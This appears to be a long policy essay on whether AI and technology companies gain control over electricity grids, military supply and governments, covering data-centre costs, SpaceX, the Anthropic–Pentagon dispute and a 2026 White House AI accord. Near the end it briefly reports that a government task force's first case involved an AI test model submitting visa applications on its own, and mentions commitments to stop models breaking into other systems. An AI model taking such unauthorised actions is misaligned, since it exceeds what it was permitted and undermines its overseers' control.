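The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that in June 2026 FERC opened proceedings on large users of electricity at every regional grid operator it regulates. Technology companies lobby over the rules for such users and have won some of what they wanted, including faster connections. But regulators make the final decision, and the rules also apply to the companies' competitors.

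### Household bills and utilities' political spending

Data centres can raise or lower other people's bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run, however much electricity its customers use, and delivers 10 TWh a year. That works out at $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre adds 2 TWh and the grid has spare capacity, the cost falls to about $83 per megawatt-hour. If the grid needs another $400 million a year of investment to serve the data centre, the cost rises to about $117, unless the data centre pays the difference.

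PJM has had little spare generating capacity. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power plants for the year from June 2025. Customers across the region share that cost, including people who live nowhere near a data centre.

Utilities or regulators in 24 American states have approved or proposed special terms for large electricity users. These include minimum payments for up to 20 years, deposits in case a company never builds its data centre, and fees for leaving early. Several hyperscalers have signed a federal pledge to keep infrastructure costs off household bills. The IEA thinks such measures should protect utilities from losses but is less sure that they will protect households. Georgia's legislature, for example, considered banning utilities from passing data-centre costs to consumers but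 chose more flexible protections instead.

An American utility typically earns a regulated return on what it builds, so a new data centre gives it a reason to invest more and to care who sits on the commission that sets its rates. In an extreme recent case of state capture, which involved no AI company, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy paid about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, who used some of it to elect allies and become speaker of the state's House of Representatives. He then pushed through a law that would have given more than $1 billion to two nuclear plants. A jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023.

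Voters can also push back. Georgians elect the commission that regulates their main utility, and in November 2025 they replaced two of its five members after a series of bill increases.

### Federal land and local refusals

The federal government has tried to speed up construction by offering its own land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies that build there avoid some local disputes, but they lease the land from the government.

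Elsewhere, residents have stopped or moved projects worth billions of dollars. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after local opposition. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, partly because of the water it would use. The developer changed the cooling system and continued the project in the surrounding county. A town can therefore keep a data centre out but often can't stop the company from building it a few miles away, where residents may share the same grid and pay some of the same costs.

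### The companies' case that they finance new supply

Technology companies argue that their money gets power plants built sooner. A wind farm or reactor can take decades to repay its cost, and few other customers will promise to buy its output for that long. Alphabet presented its purchase of Intersect as a way to add generation at the same pace as new data centres "without passing on costs to grid customers".

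There is good evidence for part of the argument that AI companies control electricity. The International Energy Agency projects that by 2027, renewable power purchase agreements for data centres will cover electricity equal to half of what commercial data centres use, up from less than a fifth in 2021. Companies have also backed new technologies. Google has agreed to buy up to 150 MW of geothermal power from Ormat, and Meta has signed agreements for more than 6 GW of nuclear capacity.

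AI companies' deals for power from new reactors are much less firm than their deals with existing nuclear plants. Between 2024 and early 2026, they signed power purchase agreements (PPAs) with existing plants for 7.1 GW, and most of these are binding. They have also announced deals for 45 GW from *small modular reactors*, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, but most of these deals are looser and lack firm financing. The first commercial small modular reactors should start operating around 2030. If AI spending fell sharply before then, many of the planned reactors would probably never be built.

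Whether a deal adds supply also depends on what the plant would have done without it. Three Mile Island Unit 1 was shut, so restarting it adds electricity to the grid. Susquehanna was already running, so Amazon's contract mostly changes who has a claim to its output, and other buyers have to find electricity elsewhere. That would change if Talen expanded the plant, which the companies have said they will explore.

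### How far owning power plants would free the companies

A company that generated all its own electricity wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection. Musk's xAI tried something close to this in Tennessee, where it installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines beside its data centre, then scaled them back once it had a 150 MW grid connection. Developers have announced or started planning more than 100 GW of gas plants for individual data centres, nearly all of them in the United States, but the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW to be in place by 2030.

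Generating electricity on site is expensive because turbines break down. To supply 1 GW as reliably as the grid does, a company needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, and at the less reliable end the electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60. Buyers may also wait five years or more for a turbine, and if all the turbines share one gas pipeline, a single failure can stop them all. A company that generates its own electricity this way depends on turbine makers and gas suppliers instead of a grid operator.

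### What would turn dependence into control

AI companies currently depend on the electricity system far more than they control it. Regulators decide whether and on what terms they can connect to the grid, and other companies own most of the power plants and wires. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets the grid operator cut off new data centres and other very large users during an emergency. AI companies have considerable bargaining power, but only as large buyers, especially where a utility expects one customer to provide most of its growth. For energy, this bargaining power supports step 1 only weakly.

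This could change if one company owned enough plants in one region. FERC checks whether a seller is *pivotal*, meaning that the region could not meet peak demand without its plants. In a region with 115 GW of plants and a peak of 100 GW, anyone who controlled more than 15 GW would be pivotal and could threaten a shortage by holding back output. Amazon's full share of Susquehanna would meet little more than 1% of PJM's 2025 peak of about 160 GW.

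Buying a utility would matter more, because its customers usually cannot choose another network. Financial groups already buy utilities. In December 2025 a Canadian pension fund and an investment firm owned by BlackRock completed their purchase of Allete, whose main utility serves about 150,000 customers in northern Minnesota. The state's utility commission had to approve the sale and still regulates the utility's rates. If a hyperscaler bought a utility and gained influence over its regulator, households would depend on a company that competed with them for electricity.

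Priority rights to electricity could have a similar effect without any change of ownership. If governments treated AI as essential to national security, they might guarantee data centres a supply during shortages and cut off homes and factories first. Ministers or regulators would still make that choice. But if companies could claim this priority themselves, and no regulator could withdraw it, the companies would be deciding who else gets electricity.

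## How dependent are armed forces on a few technology companies?

Armed forces still spend far more on ships, aircraft and missiles from traditional arms makers than on technology companies' products. But a company that receives a small part of a defence budget can still be very hard to do without if nobody else can launch the country's satellites or run its targeting software. The time an army would need to replace a supplier is therefore a better measure of dependence than the supplier's revenue.

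### The newcomers beside the established arms makers

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranks the world's 100 largest arms makers every year. Its latest ranking, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026), puts their combined arms revenue at $766 billion, the most SIPRI has recorded. Palantir and Anduril, two American companies that specialise in military AI, entered the list for the first time. Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons.

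| Company | Rank | Arms revenue in 2025 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 1 | $68.3 billion | 2.8% |
| General Dynamics | 6 | $36.6 billion | 5.8% |
| Boeing | 7 | $34.2 billion | 8.9% |
| Anduril | 80 | $2.0 billion | 115% |
| Palantir | 93 | $1.4 billion | 67% |

Anduril and Palantir together earned about 0.4% of the total. They are the fastest-growing companies on the list, but Lockheed Martin added more revenue in 2025 (about $1.9 billion) than the two combined (about $1.6 billion). Anduril is unlikely to keep growing this fast, because one large contract can double the revenue of a company its size but would barely change Lockheed's. If both companies did keep growing at their current rates, Anduril would overtake Lockheed in about five years.

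SpaceX's size as a military supplier is harder to judge, because much of its government work is for NASA. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026), the US government provided 20.9% of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion. SIPRI's previous ranking put the company's arms revenue at $1.8 billion in 2024. SpaceX therefore seems to be about as large a military supplier as Anduril.

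### Contract ceilings and money spent

News reports often make the newcomers look much larger than they are by quoting a contract's *ceiling*, the most an agency may order under it. The agency then places orders, commits money to them (an *obligation*) and pays as the company delivers, and only the last of these stages bring in revenue.

In August 2025, the US Army signed an agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. It would spend an average of $1 billion a year if it bought the maximum, but it can buy much less. Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues also mention a $795 million increase to a Palantir contract for American command and intelligence software, and a five-year, $1.1 billion contract for Anduril to develop undersea drones for the Australian navy, an average of $220 million a year.

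The same caution applies to SpaceX. *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO* (kamal, 2026) reports awards worth far more than all of SpaceX's federal revenue in 2025, but the company will presumably earn the money over several years. According to Space Odyssey Hub, SpaceX's share of one set of military launches is worth at most $5.9 billion for 28 missions through 2032, or about $210 million per mission.

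Obligations are a better guide than ceilings, and the US government publishes them on USAspending.gov. But the site leaves out classified work, including much of what SpaceX earns from Starshield, its satellite network for the US government. Published figures therefore overstate some of the newcomers' contracts and omit others.

### Launch and satellite communications

Access to space is the area where armed forces depend most on a single technology company. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, SpaceX reports that it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches in 2025. It also claims to have carried more than 80% of the mass launched into orbit worldwide each year since 2023.

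The Pentagon has two other suppliers for these launches, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Blue Origin. Developing another rocket would take much longer than hiring either of them. ULA announced its Vulcan rocket in 2015, and the Space Force did not certify it for national security missions until 2025. If SpaceX stopped flying, its competitors could probably take over the most urgent missions within a year or two, but they would need many years to launch as often as SpaceX does.

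Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had about 9,600 satellites in low orbit in March 2026, roughly three-quarters of all active satellites that can manoeuvre. Armies can also use Eutelsat's OneWeb network, which has more than 600 satellites, or older satellites in much higher orbits. An army that lost Starlink could restore basic communications fairly quickly with these alternatives, but they would carry far less data, and signals to the higher satellites take longer.

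Building a full substitute is slow even with government money. The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for a secure network of about 290 satellites, which it hopes to have working around 2030. Competitors also need rockets, and Amazon has bought launches from SpaceX for its rival network. Satellites in low orbit last only about five years, so a government that owned its satellites would still need someone to launch replacements.

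### Battlefield software

Palantir's best-known military product is the Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, uses AI to pick out possible targets, and helps officers decide which to attack and with which weapons. The United States used Maven to identify targets in its strikes on Iran from February 2026, according to ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026).

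Several companies could write software like this. Anduril sells a competing system called Lattice, the German company Helsing makes military AI, and SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) names RTX and BAE Systems among the established contractors that are adding AI to their products. Changing suppliers is the difficult part, because the new one has to connect every source of data, get approval for classified networks and retrain thousands of officers, ideally in peacetime.

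Palantir's own history suggests that changing suppliers can take years. In 2016 it successfully sued the US Army for the right to compete against a system the Army was developing with traditional contractors. Palantir already had a working product, but did not win the main contract to supply it until 2019. A change of supplier would probably take one to three years today, and longer if many Army units relied on the same software. The 2025 agreement combined 75 of the Army's contracts with Palantir and its resellers into one, which may lower the price but also makes it harder for the Army to switch.

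### Drones

Drones come from many more suppliers. Ukraine alone has hundreds of manufacturers, many of which build small, cheap aircraft that soldiers expect to lose within days. If one manufacturer failed or refused an order, an army could often find another within weeks or months. Larger autonomous vehicles take years to replace, because each depends on its own design and testing.

Many small drones use motors, batteries and magnets from China, so an army that buys from many manufacturers can still depend on one country. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) also points out that systems such as Starlink make Ukraine's use of cheap drones possible. Ukrainian operators need a satellite link to control some of their drones at long range. An army could therefore buy drones from dozens of suppliers and still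 depend on SpaceX to fly some of them.

### Cloud services and frontier models

The Pentagon tried relying on a single cloud company, then switched to four. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $10 billion, but Amazon challenged the award in court and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. New projects can go to any of them, but moving an existing system to another cloud would probably take between several months and a few years, depending on how much of the first company's own software the system uses.

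Frontier models should be the easiest of these products to replace. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, and an army can run them on its own computers. After a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic early in 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the company's models. That deadline is a rough official estimate of how long replacement takes, though software that soldiers have built around one model may behave differently with another.

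These differences weaken the general claim that a few technology companies control defence. The Pentagon has alternatives for AI models, cloud services and most drones, and has sometimes insisted on them. It has far fewer for space launch and satellite communications, and the same company leads in both.

### How SpaceX combines rockets, satellites and AI

SpaceX is the closest existing example of the kind of company that proponents of the argument fear. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The combined company now launches most of the world's satellites, owns most of those that can manoeuvre, works for the American armed forces and intelligence agencies, and builds frontier AI models in its own data centres.

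Musk controls it almost completely. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, it gave class A shares one vote each and class B shares ten. Suppose one person owned 30% of a company's shares, all of them class B, and everyone else held class A. That person's share of the votes would be

(10 × 0.30) / (10 × 0.30 + 0.70) = 3.0 / 3.7 = 81%

Musk also holds some class A shares, and SpaceX expected him to have about 82% of the votes after the sale. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) had reported 85.1% beforehand. Musk can choose the whole board and other shareholders cannot overrule him, so a defence minister who relied on SpaceX's rockets and satellites would depend on his decisions.

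The American government's position as a customer of SpaceX is weakening. Its share of the company's revenue fell from 25.2% in 2023 to 20.9% in 2025, and the AI business has grown greatly since then. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports revenue of $14.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. AI brought in $7.6 billion, mostly from a segment that includes leasing computers to other companies, while connectivity, mainly Starlink, brought in $5.3 billion and the space business $1.8 billion.

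Anthropic alone agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to the filing quoted in Willison (2026). Three months of payments come to $3.75 billion, almost as much as SpaceX earned from all federal agencies in 2025. If federal revenue had stayed at its 2025 rate, it would have made up about 7% of SpaceX's revenue last quarter. Lockheed Martin gets more than 70% of its sales from the American government, so officials can put pressure on it much more easily than on SpaceX.

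SpaceX has told investors that it may put its own launches ahead of "additional U.S. government contracts" to build data centres in orbit. The warning covers new work and doesn't mean SpaceX would break its existing contracts, but it shows that the company's AI plans could compete with the Pentagon for the same rockets.

SpaceX also depends on its customers and on governments. Either side can end the Anthropic deal with 90 days' notice, and the government can cancel its own contracts at any time. SpaceX warns that foreign governments may avoid it because it seems too close to the American military, or because its service might be cut off for political reasons. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets in a dispute with X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. Now that SpaceX and X are one company, a government angry about posts on X has a more obvious reason to retaliate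 against Starlink.

### SpaceX's energy plans

SpaceX's data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi use about a gigawatt of computing power, and the company is buying much of its own energy equipment. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to spend about $2 billion on mobile gas turbines and related equipment, Gizmodo reports. The same month, the civil rights organisation NAACP sued SpaceX's xAI, alleging that it had run 27 turbines in Mississippi without an air permit. xAI has also spent about $1 billion on Tesla's large batteries since 2024, according to Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks*.

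SpaceX generates its own power but, like other companies that do so, still depends on gas and turbine suppliers. It acknowledges its dependence in a passage of its prospectus that Webull reproduces.

In the longer term, it plans to escape these limits by putting AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. SpaceX hopes to launch the first ones as early as 2028 and eventually to add 100 gigawatts a year, which it calculates would mean lifting about a million tonnes annually. By March 2026 it had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total. If each flight of Starship, its new rocket, carried 100 tonnes, the plan would require 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

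The company also wants to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel, though the partners had not settled on any specific projects by June. Both plans show what Musk wants, but they are not yet strong evidence that SpaceX can carry them out. If both worked, SpaceX would no longer need grid operators, town councils or outside chipmakers for much of its computing. It would still need American launch licences, and its satellites would be vulnerable to attack. According to the filing, foreign governments have publicly discussed using weapons against Starlink.

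### Could defence spending create more AI competitors?

Bego expects military demand to help smaller AI companies and countries. Investment in *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military uses, has grown very quickly. Defence technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Total private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion in 2025.

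Bego argues that this could lead to competitive AI industries in more countries. Governments that fear relying on American or Chinese suppliers buy from companies at home. Those companies get a dependable first customer, and the engineers and experience they gain may spread to civilian firms, as happened in Silicon Valley. Europe, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine already have growing defence technology industries.

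This seems plausible for products that use AI, but much less so for frontier models. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX alone plans to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the last three months of 2026, which is most of what private investors put into defence worldwide in a year. A European start-up can build an excellent targeting system with a small fraction of that money, but it could not train a leading model. Bego accepts that the United States and China remain firmly ahead, calls the paper's conclusions speculative, and leaves artificial general intelligence out of the analysis. She also warns that closer ties between governments and technology companies could produce a powerful new tech-military complex, so governments could become more dependent on these companies even as competition between countries increases.

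Arms manufacturing is also spreading out, according to SIPRI's figures. American companies' share of the Top 100's revenue fell from 51% in 2020 to 46% in 2025, the lowest on record, while all 27 European companies on the list grew.

### Are the newcomers breaking up an oligopoly?

Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX all present themselves as challengers to a small group of complacent arms makers. A 2022 Pentagon report found that the number of major American aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s, mainly through mergers. In SIPRI's latest ranking, six companies earn 68% of the arms revenue of the American companies listed.

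Newcomers can save governments a lot of money, as SpaceX has done by making launches much cheaper. Phillips (2026), in *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam*, notes that SpaceX launches for the government at fixed prices, so the company pays for any cost overruns. But fixed prices don't guarantee good results. Boeing builds the KC-46A tanker aircraft at a fixed price, and deliveries are still exceptionally late.

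The launch market shows that a challenger can break one monopoly and come close to creating another. ULA flew all of these national security missions until the Air Force certified SpaceX as a competitor in 2015. Ten years later SpaceX flew nearly all of them. The Space Force has since tried to divide the work, planning 28 missions for SpaceX, 19 for ULA and 7 for Blue Origin. Using each company's percentage of missions, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

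- 10,000 when ULA had a monopoly
- 91.7² + 8.3² ≈ 8,470 for the launches in 2025
- 51.9² + 35.2² + 13.0² ≈ 4,100 for the planned missions.

Even the planned division of missions would be highly concentrated, but it would leave the Pentagon with three working suppliers. That depends on the other companies' rockets flying, so the best test is which companies have launched the missions by the early 2030s.

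Similar figures could answer the question for other products. The most useful would be the largest supplier's share of the money that governments commit each year, counted separately for launch, software, drones and cloud services. Software is such a small part of defence spending that a monopoly in it would not show up in the overall figures. If few other newcomers won large contracts, Anduril and Palantir could also take a great deal of business from Lockheed without making the market more competitive.

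Contract renewals may reveal even more than first awards. Governments could publish how many companies bid each time and how the price changed. If Palantir's renewals attracted several serious bids and its prices fell, that would support the view that newcomers bring competition. If it were usually the only bidder and its prices rose, the Army would have become dependent on Palantir in place of its earlier suppliers.

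## Do companies command governments, or governments companies?

The US government would need years to replace SpaceX, but perhaps only months to replace a frontier model. If dependence turns into political authority, as step 2 of the argument claims, SpaceX should be able to refuse a government more often than an AI lab can. The best evidence comes from cases where a company and a government wanted different things, because a contract that suits both sides doesn't show which would prevail if they disagreed.

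### Starlink in Ukraine

Just before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for Starlink. Musk switched the service on within hours, and the army soon relied on it to direct artillery and fly drones.

That September, Ukraine asked Musk to extend Starlink's coverage so that it could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn coverage off, then corrected the account to say that there had been no coverage near Crimea and Musk had declined to turn it on.

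Withdrawing a service in the middle of a battle is a greater power than declining to extend one. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also done this, ordering a shutdown in parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Ukraine had to accept Musk's decision on Crimea because it had almost no leverage over him. It couldn't build a substitute for Starlink, its courts couldn't reach him, and SpaceX had little property in the country to seize.

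The American government did better because it could pay. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not fund Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely and asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which SpaceX put at nearly $400 million for the next 12 months. After the request leaked, Musk said he would keep paying. By June 2023 the Pentagon had its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave American officials a say over service that had depended on Musk's goodwill.

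Musk's refusal to provide Starlink coverage over Crimea is good evidence that a company can veto a weaker country's military operation. It is much weaker evidence that a company can defy a great power, because the American government also feared escalation and had sanctions on Crimea. Washington may even have tried to use Starlink to put pressure on Ukraine. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access if it refused a minerals deal, though Musk denied the report. Musk's power over Ukraine was also narrow, since he had no say over its taxes, courts or choice of president.

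### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute was with its own government. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to decide for itself how to use the software it bought, within the law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the sequence from the court's opinion:

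- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- **24 February:** He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant *supply chain risk*, a legal label meant to keep unsafe products out of government systems.
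- **6 March:** The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which ended on 2 September.
- **3 June:** Hegseth declined to reconsider.

The direct financial loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about what it pays SpaceX for five days of computing power. The label was a bigger threat because it also covers contractors' work on the department's systems. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The Pentagon could therefore drive away customers that had no objection to Anthropic's terms.

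Anthropic had leverage because soldiers and analysts already used Claude. Hegseth reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies prioritize government orders. Amodei replied that this contradicted the Pentagon's other threat, since one treated Claude as essential and the other treated it as a danger. But the Pentagon had alternatives to Claude, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

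The department's reasons for the label resemble a warning about step 2. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter a model's restrictions and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt the company would keep its software running. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

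### What the courts decided

Two courts reached different results on designations of Anthropic because they applied different laws. On 27 August a federal court in northern California set aside one designation made under an older, narrower statute. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold another made under a broader 2018 law.

The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might manipulate a product so that it stops doing its job. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also held that it didn't matter that Anthropic had no kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the department cannot use old versions for ever. Judge Henderson argued in her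 dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in a list with "sabotage". Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions and enforced them.

The majority's reading gives the government a great deal of power over AI companies, because nearly all of them update their models and attach terms of use. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a supply chain risk too. CCIA, an association of technology companies, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as such a risk.

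The label stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026).

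Neither side gave way on the contract term. Anthropic kept its restrictions on Claude, and the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems. The government showed that it could exclude a company, which is different from commanding one. It would have come much closer to command if it had used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted model.

The dispute also can't show what would happen if a single lab were far ahead. Hegseth could make what the court called "a clean break" because several other companies sold similar models. If Claude had been a year ahead of every competitor, removing it might have weakened the American armed forces so much that he would have had to accept Anthropic's terms.

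### China's discipline of its technology companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, accused China's banks of having a pawnshop mentality and its regulators of holding back innovation. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell around $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 and made Ant restructure under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

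The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after China's internet regulator had advised it to wait. Within days the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. The company left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

These are serious counterexamples to the idea that a company rules whoever depends on its infrastructure. Ant's payment app had about a billion users, and many small shops relied on it. But if Ant had threatened to switch it off, officials could have arrested the managers and kept the computers running, because Ant's staff, servers and licences were all in China and no independent court could have stopped the government.

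The companies had some leverage through the economy. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value during the crackdown, and from 2022 the government softened its approach as growth slowed. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met Ma and other founders publicly to show support. The meeting may have been a concession to business, but Xi made it on his own terms, more than four years after stopping Ant's share sale. The state has also acquired small stakes, known as *golden shares*, in some technology companies' subsidiaries, which can come with a board seat.

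China's example doesn't transfer easily to democracies, where a judge can overrule a minister, as one did in California. But it suggests that owning important infrastructure is not enough to give a company political authority. The company also needs some protection from the state's police, whether from the law, from powerful friends, or from having its important assets abroad, as SpaceX did when it dealt with Ukraine.

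### What companies promised in the White House Accord

American AI companies have all these protections to some degree, and their leaders have recently been negotiating with the president in person. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so the accord is not limited to systems far more capable than people.

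The accord has four voluntary steps. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, give their own safety staff enough authority to stop the models breaking into other systems, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The text adds that "it may make sense" to write the steps into law later.

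The accord itself set no deadlines or penalties. On 3 December the White House published dates that it had agreed with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
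| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the controls, and try to have its independent board committee meet to check progress |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the last commitment is only an aim, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone outside it learning whether its controls work.

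Nobody can sue a company for breaking an agreement that is only "morally binding", as Trump called this one, but other laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might face a case. That would punish the false claim but wouldn't make the company commission an audit. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

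### What the Super Intelligence Force does

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

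The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton is running a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, including who controls AI models and who is accountable for them.

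The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then told all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them, and they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. In November the Justice Department set up its own group to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes this group as the department's main link to the Force, which connects the Force to people who can prosecute.

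### State control or self-regulation?

The accord can be seen as state control because the president summoned the heads of the leading AI companies, obtained their signatures and, two months later, got them to agree to dates. Intelligence and defence officials lead the body that oversees the companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the order to report rogue behaviour a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Other AI companies also saw Anthropic lose the Pentagon as a customer in March, so a promise that is voluntary in law may still feel compulsory to them.

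The accord can be read as self-regulation, partly because an industry executive reportedly drafted it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang gathered support for it among the other lunch guests. Some of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the wording. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed, and neither appears to have been penalised. The signatories also hire their own auditors.

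The administration's other decisions are mostly consistent with self-regulation too. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never stifle the technology. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the Force is also meant to prevent overregulation. A June executive order had invited companies to give security agencies early access to their most capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to block a release.

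On the present evidence, the accord is better described as self-regulation, though that does not describe the government's whole relationship with the companies. When the government wanted something as a customer, it used one of its harshest procurement powers within days. On public safety, it has so far accepted promises that one of the companies drafted. It probably has the power to demand more, and not doing so is as much Trump's choice as the companies'.

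### A merger of interests

The president and the companies may be strengthening each other, although both readings assume they are on opposite sides. A head of government can offer contracts, permits, export licences, diplomatic help and protection from regulators. Company owners can offer campaign money, investment announcements, control of social networks and, increasingly, AI that does officials' work. Each favour makes its recipient a more useful ally. If the alliance lasts, the companies gain an advantage over less favoured competitors, and the leader gains money and tools that opponents lack.

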